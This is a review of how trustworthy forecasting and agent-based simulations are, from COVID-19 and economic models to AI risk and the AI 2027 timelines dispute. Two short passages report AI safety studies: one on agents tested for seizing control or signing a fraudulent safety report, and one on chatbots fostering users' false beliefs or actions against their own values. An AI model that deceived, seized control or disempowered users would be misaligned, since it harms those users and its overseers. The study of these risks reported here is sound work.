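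Bhatia and colleagues scored their own forecasts and set no standard for success in advance, but their results are plausible. They estimate that death follows infection by about 19 days, so most of the people who will die of the virus next week have already caught it, and many already appear in the case counts. Forecasters of cases lack this early signal, because next week's patients may not yet be infected.

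This record suggests that someone who needs a forecast for next week gains little from simulating every person, and that a simple model is easier to keep running. Bhatia and colleagues updated theirs for more than 100 weeks, while many other groups forecasting for several countries gave up. The record does not show that simple models are better than agent-based ones in general, because Bhatia and colleagues forecast deaths a few weeks ahead, while Covasim's users had to forecast cases two to three months ahead. Simple models also do badly over long periods, as Bowie and Friston's 2022 forecast shows.

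### Policy claims in 536 studies

Few agent-based studies of COVID-19 offered forecasts that anyone could check. *All Models Are Wrong, but Can They Be Useful?* (2026) reviewed 536 such studies published from 2020 to 2023 and found nine that aimed to forecast the epidemic under existing conditions. More than half explored the effects of policies or behaviour, such as school closures, masks or vaccination.

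Nevertheless, 354 studies, about two thirds, stated that their models or results could inform policy or other decisions. The reviewers compared these with the rest:

| | All 536 studies | 354 that claimed policy use | 182 that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported some form of evaluation | 76% | 80% | 69% |
| Reported validation | 35% | 41% | 24% |
| Involved officials or other users | 14% | 17% | 7% |
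| Shared their code | 41% | 39% | 45% |
| Built on an existing model | 36% | 34% | 42% |

"Some form of evaluation" is a weak standard. Calibration was the most common form, at 49%, followed by sensitivity analysis (39%), validation (35%) and verification (13%). Only 12 studies described a systematic framework that included all four. At least 209 studies offered advice to decision-makers without reporting any check of the model against the real world, and the number may be higher because the reviewers also counted comparison with another model as validation.

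Modellers shared their code slightly less often when they claimed policy use, though outsiders then had more reason to inspect it. Few modellers worked with the people they hoped to advise. Modellers reported in only 16 of the 536 studies that officials or other users had applied the results to a decision.

The teams had some excuse, since they were working under great pressure with poor data, and some probably verified their programs without reporting it. Practice also improved, and the share of studies reporting validation rose from 22% in 2020 to 43% in 2023. But a government that needed advice in spring 2020 had to rely on the early models.

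### Forecasts from economic models

Economics offers more encouraging results. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona describe two main successes.

The first is a model of the Austrian economy by Poledna and colleagues (2023), built at the scale of the real economy. They tested its forecasts of economic output on held-out data against those of two other models. One was a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium model, the type central banks usually use. The other was a *vector autoregression*, which forecasts each economic variable from recent values of all of them and assumes almost nothing about how people behave. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona report that the agent-based model "competed" with both. These are serious benchmarks, so matching them shows that an agent-based model can forecast an economy. However, their review does not give the size of the errors or how far ahead the forecasts went. The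 distance matters because a model could do as well as the others one quarter ahead and much worse over three years.

In the second case, Pichler and colleagues (2022) forecast how far the British economy would shrink in the second quarter of 2020. The agents in their model are industries that trade with one another, so a shutdown in one can leave others without supplies or customers. According to Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona, the team made the forecast before the official figures came out, and it was more accurate than those of most public and private institutions.

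This is stronger evidence than a test on held-out data, but Pichler and colleagues entered the restrictions that the government had imposed on each industry, so they did not have to predict the lockdown itself. The model calculated its consequences. The forecast also covered only one quarter in one country. When many institutions forecast the same number, some will come close by luck, and only repeated forecasts can show whether this team's result was more than luck.

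Later work has mostly used these models for purposes other than forecasting. Researchers applied Poledna and colleagues' model to Canada and attributed the inflation after the pandemic first to the cost of inputs, then to expectations of further inflation, and finally to demand from other firms. Later inflation figures cannot confirm this explanation as they could a forecast. The New York model of the pandemic recession extends Pichler and colleagues' model, but it reproduced the first lockdown only after it had happened.

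Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona say they chose their examples as success stories, so their review can't show how often such forecasts fail. Houdroge and colleagues reported all 72 of their team's projections, including the 45 misses. Economists would need a similar count to know how reliable their models are.

### Why some forecasts succeeded

The accuracy of the forecasts seems to have depended more on what the forecasters knew about the coming weeks than on the type of model. Models that simulate individuals, such as Covasim and MOCOS-agent1, had both good and bad results, and so did compartmental models. Pichler and colleagues knew which industries the government had closed, and the Polish teams correctly expected new restrictions. When Covasim's users guessed wrong about policy, they succeeded in 2 of 21 places.

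Forecasts were also more accurate when the outcome was already on its way, as with deaths among people who had already caught the virus. Similarly, companies probably sign contracts for AI customer service some months before they cut call-centre jobs, so a forecaster with access to the contracts could predict those cuts fairly well without simulating the whole economy. Nobody has such an early signal for the state of society in ten years.

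The most reliable forecasters combined several models and checked their results often. Epidemiologists could do this because they received new counts every week. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* describes shared software for collecting, combining and scoring such forecasts, which makes new collaborative projects easier to set up. People who forecast AI adoption or its effect on jobs could do the same with forecasts for the next quarter or year, though this would not test their claims about a society that does not yet exist.

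Long-range forecasts about AI would face the problem that the Scenario Modeling Hub had with new variants, because a new AI model may behave quite differently from its predecessors, as GPT-5.6 did in the simulated AI race.

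## Using a model that cannot predict well

Nobody is likely to forecast the state of an AI-saturated society ten years ahead with much accuracy. But a government can choose between two rules without knowing how many AI failures there will be in 2036, as long as it knows which rule would leave fewer and whether the difference is large enough to justify that rule's drawbacks. Whether a model can guide action therefore depends on the decision as well as the model. A rough check is to list the outputs the model could plausibly give and ask which would lead to a different choice. If none would, the model can't help with that decision, however accurate it is.

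### A ranking that holds across models

Suppose a regulator worries about AI failures that spread between firms. Ten faults a year arise independently, and each failure triggers *R* more on average, so the expected total is 10/(1 − *R*). The regulator can make no new rule. It can require testing before release, which halves the initial faults to five. Or it can require firms to keep a backup supplier, which lowers *R* by 0.1. Three teams of modellers agree on all of this but disagree about *R*. Their models give these numbers of failures a year:

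| | Model 1 (*R* = 0.5) | Model 2 (*R* = 0.8) | Model 3 (*R* = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule | 20 | 50 | 200 |
| Testing | 10 | 25 | 100 |
| Backup suppliers | 17 | 33 | 67 |

Models 1 and 2 differ by a factor of 2.5 on the size of the harm, but both rank testing first, backups second and no rule last. If these were the only two models, the regulator could choose testing without knowing which was right. Model 3 ranks backups first, because a small cut in *R* prevents far more failures when *R* is close to 1. The order changes at *R* = 0.9, where testing and backups each leave 50 failures.

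Even when two models rank the options the same way, whether the best option is worth its cost depends on how much harm it prevents. Testing prevents 10 failures in Model 1 and 25 in Model 2, so if it costs as much as 20 failures would, it is worth having only in Model 2.

The three models also share assumptions that may be wrong. If the backup suppliers all run on the same base model as the main ones, one fault disables both, so *R* does not fall. In Model 3, there would then be 200 failures with backups, twice as many as with testing.

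### Policies that do tolerably in many futures

When models disagree on the ranking, the usual advice is to give each one a probability and choose the policy with the best average result. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed *robust decision making* for cases where nobody can defend such probabilities. It starts from the policies instead of from a forecast:

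1. List the policies under consideration and say what would count as a tolerable result.
2. Run each policy through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions.
3. Find the conditions under which each policy fails.
4. Change the policies to cover those conditions, often by adding a trigger for a later step, and run them again.
5. Show the decision-makers the remaining trade-offs.

One common measure is *regret*, the gap between a policy's result and the best result available in the same future. In the example, the regrets are:

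| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule | 10 | 25 | 133 | 133 |
| Testing | 0 | 0 | 33 | 33 |
| Backup suppliers | 7 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Testing is the best policy in two of the three models, but a cautious regulator might still prefer backups, which are never far from the best. Alternatively, the regulator might decide that 70 failures a year is the most the industry can tolerate. Failures exceed that limit once *R* is above 0.86 without a new rule, 0.93 with testing, and 0.96 with backups. The regulator could therefore begin with testing and write into the law that firms must add backups if *R* appears to rise above 0.9.

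The method depends heavily on which futures the analyst includes. Without Model 3, testing has no regret. If the analyst adds a model with *R* = 0.99, the regret from testing rises to 409, and that one extreme case dominates the comparison. The analyst no longer has to assign probabilities, but must still decide which futures are plausible enough to include.

### Measuring what could change the choice

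A model can also show which fact is worth finding out before deciding. Suppose the regulator considers the three models equally likely. Backups would then leave an average of 38.9 failures a year and testing 45, so the regulator would choose backups. If it could first learn which model was right, it would choose testing in Models 1 and 2 and backups in Model 3, for an average of 33.9. Knowing *R* would therefore prevent up to five failures a year on average, and a study of *R* is not worth funding if it costs more than those failures would.

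This differs from asking which input causes most of the uncertainty in the output. Suppose experts agree that *R* is between 0.5 and 0.85. The number of failures would still vary widely across that range, so a sensitivity analysis would rank *R* as important. But testing beats backups throughout the range, so a better estimate of *R* would not help the regulator choose between them.

Measuring *R* can also take a lot of data in the cases where it matters. The regulator could estimate *R* by tracing failures and counting how many more each one triggered. If those counts vary as independent random events do, and *R* is really 0.8, the regulator would need to trace about 320 failures to show fairly reliably that *R* is below 0.9. If *R* is really 0.95, it would need to trace about 1,500 to show that *R* is above 0.9.

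### What Report 9 supported in March 2020

The Imperial College team published Report 9 on 16 March 2020, when Britain was deciding whether to slow the epidemic (*mitigation*) or to reverse its growth (*suppression*). Edeling and colleagues later found that the recorded deaths fell outside the ranges they obtained from the model. Only some of the report's conclusions could still hold with errors of that size.

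A government did not need an accurate forecast of deaths to see that mitigation would probably overwhelm hospitals. Ferguson and colleagues estimated that even the best mitigation package would leave peak demand for intensive-care beds at eight times surge capacity. If that estimate had been four times too high, demand would still have been double what hospitals could provide.

The simulations also supported restrictions that respond to events over restrictions of fixed length. With the earliest trigger, 60 new intensive-care cases a week, and with case isolation and household quarantine throughout, the results were:

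| *R*<sub>0</sub> | Peak beds, with school and university closures | Time under distancing, with closures | Peak beds, without closures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 920 | 58% | 3,300 |
| 2.2 | 1,100 | 70% | 7,600 |
| 2.4 | 1,200 | 78% | 11,000 |
| 2.6 | 1,400 | 85% | 15,000 |

With closures, peak demand stayed far below the limit of about 5,000 beds at every value of *R*<sub>0</sub>, whereas without them it did so only at the lowest value. Closures are therefore close to the kind of policy Lempert and colleagues look for, one that is tolerable in every future tested. But they shifted the uncertainty from the number of patients to the length of the restrictions, and so to their cost.

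In all 20 combinations of *R*<sub>0</sub> and trigger in the report, adding school and university closures to case isolation and distancing led to fewer deaths than adding household quarantine. But every run assumed that children transmit the virus as much as adults do. If children transmitted it much less, closing schools would have achieved less, and these runs could not show how much less.

The report could not show that the benefits of suppression outweighed its harms. Ferguson and colleagues say they did not consider ethics or economics and that the costs would be enormous. They still conclude that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time". That follows if "viable" means keeping patients within hospital capacity. A government also had to weigh lost schooling, lost income and other illnesses, and the model included none of these.

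The report also could not rank policies that nobody had simulated. Two weeks later, in *Computational Models That Matter During a Global Pandemic Outbreak* (2020), the agent-based modelling specialists Squazzoni, Polhill and colleagues relayed the criticism that the Imperial model left out other options. They cited a critique that examined strict contact tracing and large-scale testing. Ferguson and colleagues did discuss testing and tracing, saying these would become more feasible once cases had fallen, but did not compare them with the packages in their tables. Squazzoni and colleagues also objected that outsiders could not yet inspect the program, and that models of this kind neglect how people respond to the rules. They warned that a good model of a pandemic is not always a good model for policy advice.

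### The foot-and-mouth cull of 2001

Foot-and-mouth disease spreads quickly among cattle, sheep and pigs. The traditional response is to find infected animals and slaughter them, along with any they may have infected. When the disease broke out in Britain in 2001, the first efforts to kill infected animals and bury them within 24 hours were too slow. *Modeling disease spread* (Kahn 2009) describes how an ad hoc group of mathematical modellers then helped to devise the *contiguous cull*, the automatic slaughter of susceptible livestock on every farm next to an infected one. Kahn puts the number of animals killed at nearly six million.

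Kitching and colleagues, in *Use and abuse of mathematical models*, object that "unvalidated predictive models" drove the policy. Mansley, Donaldson and colleagues, in *Destructive tension*, find that traditional slaughter, combined with a ban on moving livestock, had already brought the spread under control seven days before the contiguous cull began. If so, the cull can't have turned the epidemic around, though it could still have shortened the rest of it. The dates alone don't show whether it did.

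The modellers later tested their work more strictly. Tildesley, Deardon and colleagues (2008), in *Accuracy of models for the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic*, note that these models had generally been praised for matching fairly coarse data. They instead checked whether a model could identify the individual farms that became infected, and it was right for only 5% to 15% of them. They attribute this low accuracy to chance, because two runs of the same model agreed with each other about equally poorly, and they conclude that this type of model represented the epidemic reliably.

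That is a reasonable defence of the model as a description of how the disease spreads, since a forecaster in the Game of Life can also know how many squares will survive without knowing which. It is a weaker defence of the cull. A model that can't pick out the farms might still show correctly that killing animals on all neighbouring farms would shorten the epidemic. But to support the policy, it also had to compare the cull with the best alternative, such as carrying out the traditional slaughter faster, and a good match with the epidemic that happened does not test that comparison.

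The two decisions also differed in how easily a government could correct a mistake. It can reopen schools if a model proves wrong, although the pupils have still lost the time, but it can't bring back a slaughtered herd. If waiting a week for better evidence would do little harm, an irreversible policy should need stronger support from a model than a reversible one. In a fast epidemic waiting may do great harm, which is why both groups of modellers had to give advice before anyone could test their models properly.

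### Models that serve to persuade

*The Future of Agent-Based Modeling* is an essay by the creator of AgentMaps, a tool for simulating people on a map. After consulting with hundreds of users in many fields, the creator concluded that agent-based modelling is "mostly useless" for solving real problems, though "useful for persuasion". The essay argues that businesses tend to use such models to justify arbitrary decisions "with a veneer of technicality". It makes an exception for supply chains and transport, where rules and routes constrain what people can do.

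This is one practitioner's testimony, and the essay does not support its harshest examples, which concern COVID-19. But someone who built a popular tool had a strong incentive to be less critical. The criticism is also consistent with the review of 536 pandemic models, in which two thirds were presented as relevant to policy but only 16 studies reported that anyone had used the results in a decision.

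Modellers are rarely experts on the behaviour they simulate, and one wrong behaviour among a hundred can make a model diverge from reality. The essay blames these difficulties rather than laziness or bad incentives. It proposes letting a program search for models that fit the data while a person steers the search by intuition. This might produce better fits, but where many models fit equally well, the person's intuition would decide between them. The resulting model could be even more persuasive without being any more likely to be true.

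Squazzoni and colleagues describe how a model can be used to persuade without any dishonesty. Once a dominant political coalition has an accepted model, it can support its policy for years by updating the data and leaving the basic assumptions alone. A decision-maker can guard against this by writing down, before the first run, which results would lead to a different choice. If no result would, the model is being used to justify a decision already made.

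### What a workshop of 22 experts concluded

AI safety researchers have started to discuss these problems. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. It covers catastrophic misuse, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and weapons, and some forms of loss of control. It doesn't cover job losses, so it addresses gradual disempowerment only indirectly.

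The participants doubted that more complex models are justified when data are so poor. Extra detail can give a false sense of accuracy and make results depend on badly supported assumptions. Jackson and colleagues illustrate this with correlations between parameters. Five parameters form 10 pairs that could be correlated, and ten form 45. Most current models treat the parameters as independent, which can greatly change the result. If an attack has three steps and an AI system has a 10% chance of enabling each, the chance that it enables all three is 0.1% if the steps are independent, but 10% if one underlying ability decides them all.

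Using several models instead of a single best one drew more agreement. Jackson and colleagues argue that if two models give very different figures for annual damage but both rank safeguard A above B and B above C, the shared ranking is a good sign, and may matter more for a decision than accuracy. The regulator's example supports this, but only if the models do not share the assumption that produces the ranking. Jackson and colleagues also suggest averaging models, as weather forecasters do, giving more weight to those that predict better. Forecasters can check their models every day, but for catastrophes that have not happened, the weights would have to come from judgement.

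They also discuss *lower bounds*. Any model covers only some of the ways AI could cause harm, so its total may be too low. A low total can still be good enough for choosing safeguards. If the attacks in a model cause $40 million of damage a year, and a safeguard that costs $5 million would prevent half of it, the safeguard pays for itself whatever the model omits, unless the safeguard makes the omitted dangers worse. But the same figure is useless to a regulator who must show that total damage will stay under $100 million. And $40 million is not a lower bound if the modeller has exaggerated the included attacks.

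A popular proposal for regulation is that developers model their systems' risks and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) suggests this approach and argues that scenarios without estimates can't support real trade-offs. That is right when an option has drawbacks, but comparing a result with a fixed limit requires knowing the absolute level of risk, which these models estimate worst.

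The workshop paper mentions agent-based modelling only briefly. Jackson and colleagues observe that most risk models are snapshots, in which attackers follow one plan and defenders do not adapt. They name agent-based models as one alternative but do not assess how well these would work. Modelling how attackers and defenders adapt would remove this weakness, but it would add the kind of parameters that the workshop participants thought nobody could estimate.

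The central difficulty in validating a model of AI risk is that waiting for the catastrophes that would test it defeats its purpose. One partial remedy is to test the model's components. For example, a model may assume that an AI system doubles a novice hacker's chance of completing some step of an attack. Researchers can test this by giving the system to randomly chosen novices and comparing them with novices who don't have it.

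### The dispute over AI 2027

A dispute that began in 2025 shows what standards people in AI safety apply to one another's models. It concerned *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. *AI 2027* supported its story with a simulation of when AI would be able to replace the programmers at a leading AI company. The simulation extrapolates the *time horizon* of AI systems and is not agent-based. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a person.

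A computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym took the program apart. In one version of the forecast, the time horizon started at 15 minutes and first doubled in 4.5 months, and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

The curve reaches an infinite time horizon in under four years, whatever the starting horizon. When someone changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation still put the median arrival of the superhuman programmer at 2035. The original program also treated the 10% figure as certain, although the result depended heavily on it.

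The physicist made other objections that apply to simulations of any kind. Two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, fitted the historical data about equally well, but by 2030 one reached infinity and the other reached a time horizon of a few months. When run backwards, the model implied that AI progress was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, while one of the forecasters had put the speed-up from AI assistance at 3% to 30%. The team had also publicised a graph that its model did not produce. The physicist wanted either strong theoretical reasons or a match with existing data before anyone based decisions on such a model, and recommended plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty. A critic would find far more to question in an agent-based model of a whole society than in this program, which had only about 300 lines.

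The forecasters admitted several mistakes, promised corrections and paid the critic $500, but they did not concede the main point. They said that nobody could yet validate every important factor with data, that leaving those factors out would be worse, and that their model was probably the least bad one available. Publishing it let others see and attack its reasoning, which is a good argument for publication. However, as one commenter replied, analysis "isn't graded on a curve", so the best available model may still not be good enough.

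A writer on AI governance accepted most of the technical criticism but rejected the accompanying advice. Someone who ignores the forecast and carries on as before is also relying on a model, usually an unstated one in which nothing drastic happens soon. AI policy may also have no robust plan, because the best steps with three years left differ from the best steps with thirty.

The point about inaction is correct, but it does not make the forecast more accurate. It shifts attention to the consequences of being wrong. Suppose preparing for very capable AI costs *C* whether or not it arrives, and being unprepared when it arrives causes a loss of *L*, all of which preparation would prevent. Preparing is then worthwhile if the probability of arrival is above *C*/*L*. If *L* is ten times *C*, that threshold is 10%. The forecasters' revised models gave a 25% to 40% chance of superhuman programmers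 by the end of 2027. They thought the chance would still be above 10% without the disputed curve, if one accepted the rest of their model. On those figures, the dispute over the curve would not change the decision. If *L* is only three times *C*, the threshold is about 33% and the dispute could change it.

The forecasts kept changing. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the original forecasters, moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would sooner lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. By then the team had a new model with 33 parameters. METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, offered an alternative with eight in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). METR pointed out that one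 parameter of the larger model, which sets whether successive doublings get easier, could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

The team's next revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), concedes that forecasts from time horizons have "huge weaknesses", partly because nobody knows which time horizon would correspond to an automated coder. The team now prefers to extrapolate *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 now and 20 for an automated coder, with the excess over 1 doubling every five months. The excess would then grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. This would take 13 months if the uplift today is 4, as a survey of staff at the AI company Anthropic suggests, and 33 months if it is 1.2, the top of a range that METR estimated in a study but thought was biased downward. If growth continues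 at the same rate, the new method is therefore less sensitive to today's uplift than the old one was to its disputed parameter.

Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because forecasts based on uplift, company revenue and time horizons gave nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent teams, since one person guessed the parameters for all three forecasts, and the update acknowledges that existing views may have influenced the choices. The team also compared *AI 2027* with actual events and estimated that progress had run at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace. The team's other two forecasters both adjusted the model's output for errors they could not identify, and one cut the probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

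## What evidence would justify trust, and how one published simulation fares

The early part of the *AI 2027* scenario could be compared with events within about a year. Nobody can check a simulation of an AI-saturated society this way, because no such society exists. Researchers can still test parts of it, and how much testing it needs depends on how it will be used.

### Why an epidemic is easier to test

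A modeller of AI's effects on society has no past case to fit. Epidemiologists faced a new virus in 2020, but they had records of earlier epidemics and received new counts every week from dozens of countries. Earlier machines replaced many kinds of work, but people still ran the firms and governments that bought them, and gradual disempowerment would change that. If people permanently lost their influence, the first observation would come too late to correct the model.

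AI systems also change quickly. Dave and colleagues collected benchmark records from eight leading laboratories and found that the typical laboratory improves its best score on a given test every 2.5 to 3.3 months. A two-year study of how people delegate to AI would therefore span seven to ten such improvements. Viruses mutate too, but their variants still spread from person to person in much the same ways.

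Finally, people respond to forecasts about AI. Suppose AI would make 60% of lending decisions by 2030 if nobody published a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast *f* leads banks and lawmakers to hold back by half a point. The actual share is then

*y* = 60 − 0.5*f*.

If a modeller publishes a forecast of 60%, the actual figure will be 30% and the modeller will appear badly wrong, although the model correctly predicted what would have happened had the forecast not been published. Only a forecast of 40% comes true, and to find it the modeller would need to know how strongly readers react.

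Forecasts can also fulfil themselves. If customers believe a prediction that their bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. The same bank might have survived if they had heard a reassuring prediction, so either forecast could have come true. Petr Jedlička uses this example in *Why do we need social singularity?* and objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedbacks that make matters worse but none that limit the harm. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a social upheaval before the technology arrives. This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but a modeller would have to include another reaction of unknown strength.

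Even a complete record of events would not show what would have happened under a different policy. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) conclude in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* that ordinary measures of predictive accuracy cannot validate simulations of this kind. They are right about policies that affect a whole society at once, but too pessimistic about small policies, since a regulator can apply a rule to randomly chosen firms and compare them with the rest.

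### Testing mechanisms one at a time

A modeller who can't test the whole simulation can test its rules separately. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) does this for several factors that may influence how much people trust a robot. The modellers set each factor to ten different levels, ran the simulation 50 times at each level, and calculated how strongly the factor correlated with trust. They compared the result with a correlation that other researchers had pooled from published studies of people.

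The simulated correlation for a person's general readiness to trust was 0.15. The published correlation was 0.22, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.30, and the modellers counted the factor as validated because 0.15 falls within that interval. But 0.15 is about a third lower than 0.22, and this kind of test is easier to pass when the evidence is weaker, because weak evidence produces a wide interval. It would be better to decide beforehand how large an error is acceptable for the simulation's purpose.

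Testing mechanisms separately can also miss their combined effect. Suppose that each failure of an AI system causes 0.6 further failures on average because users copy one another, and another 0.5 because firms share suppliers. Alone, the first mechanism leads to an average of 2.5 failures in total, including the initial one, and the second leads to 2. Together they give *R* = 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1, so failures can spread through the whole network. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that real AI agents may be unsafe together even if each passes a safety test. It recommends testing the assembled system over many rounds, in conditions close to those in which it will be used.

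### Re-creating the flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and soon recovered most of the loss. The episode attracts modellers because computer programs did much of the trading and exchanges kept detailed records of it.

*Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018) simulates a market at a quarter of the real scale. The modellers made one fund sell in a pattern that matched the distressed trader's in the real crash. Offers to buy almost disappeared just before the simulated price fell sharply, and the price then recovered. In *Rock around the Clock* (2014), the crashes come mainly from high-frequency traders, whose programs react to small price changes. These traders open wide gaps between buying and selling prices, and many of them sell at the same moment.

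This is another case of equifinality, and the two models lead to different remedies. The first suggests limits on how fast a large fund may sell. The second suggests rules for high-frequency traders, but with a trade-off. Faster order cancellation made its crashes more frequent but shorter, so slowing cancellation would presumably make them less frequent but longer.

A model's fit to features it wasn't tuned to match is more informative than its fit to the crash. The real market stayed unusually volatile after the crash, but the market in the 2018 model did not, because its traders place orders without any lasting reaction to volatility. A modeller could make such tests routine by choosing in advance which features to fit and which to keep for testing. Ordinary days matter too, because a model that matches 6 May perfectly but crashes on one normal day in twenty makes the market too fragile.

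Simulations of AI agents that trade or negotiate at high speed should probably have to pass a test like this. Passing would be much weaker evidence for trusting a simulation of a slow loss of human influence, because the crash and recovery took less than an hour and the exchange's rules for matching buyers with sellers were known exactly.

### Experiments with many AI agents

If the simulated actors stand for AI systems, researchers can sometimes experiment on the systems themselves. In a *naming game*, two agents from a larger population each choose a name for something, and they succeed if the names match. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such populations can develop a strong shared bias even when no single agent has one, and that a small group that always uses a different name can overturn an established convention. Testing agents one at a time would reveal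 neither effect. But agents in a naming game have no owners, money or competing instructions, any of which could change how easily a convention spreads.

*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes AI agents that were rewarded in training for what the group achieved and could share results on message boards. In the safety tests, no agent took control from humans or joined a cyberattack. At every training stage tested, at least 99% of the agents in the engineer role refused to sign a doctored safety report.

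Whether 99% is high enough depends on how many signatures the fraud needs. If each agent independently has a 1% chance of signing, the chance that at least one of a hundred agents signs is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 63%. Copies of one model are unlikely to be independent, so nearly all might refuse one wording of the request and many might accept another. The developers also say the model is less capable overall than the most advanced models, so the result is limited evidence about those.

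Some alignment researchers want much larger experiments. One proposes putting populations of AI agents into open-ended environments and measuring, for example, whether the group does better when its members can make binding commitments. The researcher mainly worries that results from short, simple experiments may not carry over to long, complicated real events, and that some assumptions about this may never be testable. More realistic experiments can also be more dangerous, for instance if the agents need internet access. However, AI agents may come to deal mostly with one another because they work so fast, and the experiments would then have less of the human world to imitate.

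Researchers can get data from deployed agents without running an experiment. Moltbook, a discussion site meant only for AI agents, opened in January 2026. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analyses its first eight months, covering more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. Their activity followed many of the statistical regularities of human online communities but also showed some distinctive patterns. However, people dispute how many of the accounts are AI agents, and humans may have produced some of the human-like patterns.

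### Forecasts registered in advance

Sites like Moltbook, surveys of firms and records of AI use produce new figures every month or quarter, so a modeller can publish a forecast and check it later. For societies of language-model agents, *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026) recommends precautions familiar from the COVID-19 comparisons, such as choosing the baselines in advance. It also recommends stating beforehand how large an error is acceptable and giving the baselines the same information as the model. Finally, it recommends reporting separately how well the model does when run on its own and how well it forecasts after seeing the first part of the real data.

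The last distinction matters because a model that is corrected every week may look accurate and still drift far from reality over a year without corrections. A simulation of an AI-saturated society has to run without corrections, since data from the 2030s don't exist yet.

### What 1.5 million conversations can measure

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of disempowerment in real use of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and a third, Raymond Douglas, co-wrote the original argument about gradual disempowerment. In the paper, a person is *situationally disempowered* to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that do not reflect their own values, or act against those values.

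A transcript seldom reveals a person's real values, so the study mainly measured the potential for each of these. A chatbot that confirms a user's belief in a government plot creates potential for a distorted view of reality. Sending a partner messages exactly as the chatbot wrote them creates potential for actions the user would not otherwise have chosen.

They took 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. One language model filtered out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Some of the findings were:

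| Finding | Rate |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for distorted beliefs | 0.076% of conversations |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against the user's own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential, relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| Moderate or severe potential, software development | below 1% |

At 100 million conversations a day, the first rate would mean about 76,000 severe cases daily.

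The ratings are less certain than these figures suggest. More than 95% of them fell within one level of a human's rating, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A program that rated everything "mild" would meet it whenever the human did not choose "severe". Small error rates can also distort estimates of rare events. The 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 conversations, and if the program wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about 750 of those would be mistakes. The figures could also be too low, because the filter missed around a tenth of the moderate and severe cases, and users who come to regret a decision may never return to say so. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

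Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, especially from about May or June 2025. The share could rise without any change in behaviour. For example, if 50 of 1,000 rated conversations in a month have such potential, the share is 5%. If the AI then improves and 400 complaints about simple mistakes disappear, the same 50 make up 8.3% of the remaining 600. The rise also appeared within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't be the whole explanation, but they do not attribute the rise to any single cause.

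The study is most useful to a modeller as a test of separate mechanisms. Users gave disempowering conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, which gives some support to the idea that they like such answers. There is less support for the idea that companies therefore train their AI to give more of them. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out disempowering answers and used a *preference model*, a program that scores answers during training, to pick the best of up to 32 replies. Picking this way did not change the rate of disempowering answers much. A modeller whose simulation shows training on approval quickly making AI more disempowering would have to explain this result.

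The study covers one company's chatbot, and it can't track a person across conversations or show what that person would have done without AI. Its definition also excludes lost skills unless people need them to see the world accurately or act on their values, so workers could lose many of their job skills without any change in these rates.

Gradual disempowerment is mainly about institutions. Sharma and colleagues suggest that teams of people and AI will compete with people working alone before AI competes with people directly, and that society's values could drift if the teams win while their members defer to the AI. To test this, researchers would have to compare such teams' decisions with those of people working alone and find out whether the teams' firms gain customers, but chat records contain neither kind of data.

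### Requirements for three uses

Alignment researchers have said more about why large simulations are worth building than about when to believe them. Participants in the AI risk modelling workshop came closest to a standard by favouring rankings that several models share. People who study simulation itself give more detailed criteria. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) proposes testing whether agents respond sensibly to limits and incentives, whether changing a rule moves the outcome in a consistent direction, and whether a comparison holds under new seeds and reworded prompts. It also recommends *negative controls*, changes that should make no difference. Ye and colleagues ask for similar robustness audits.

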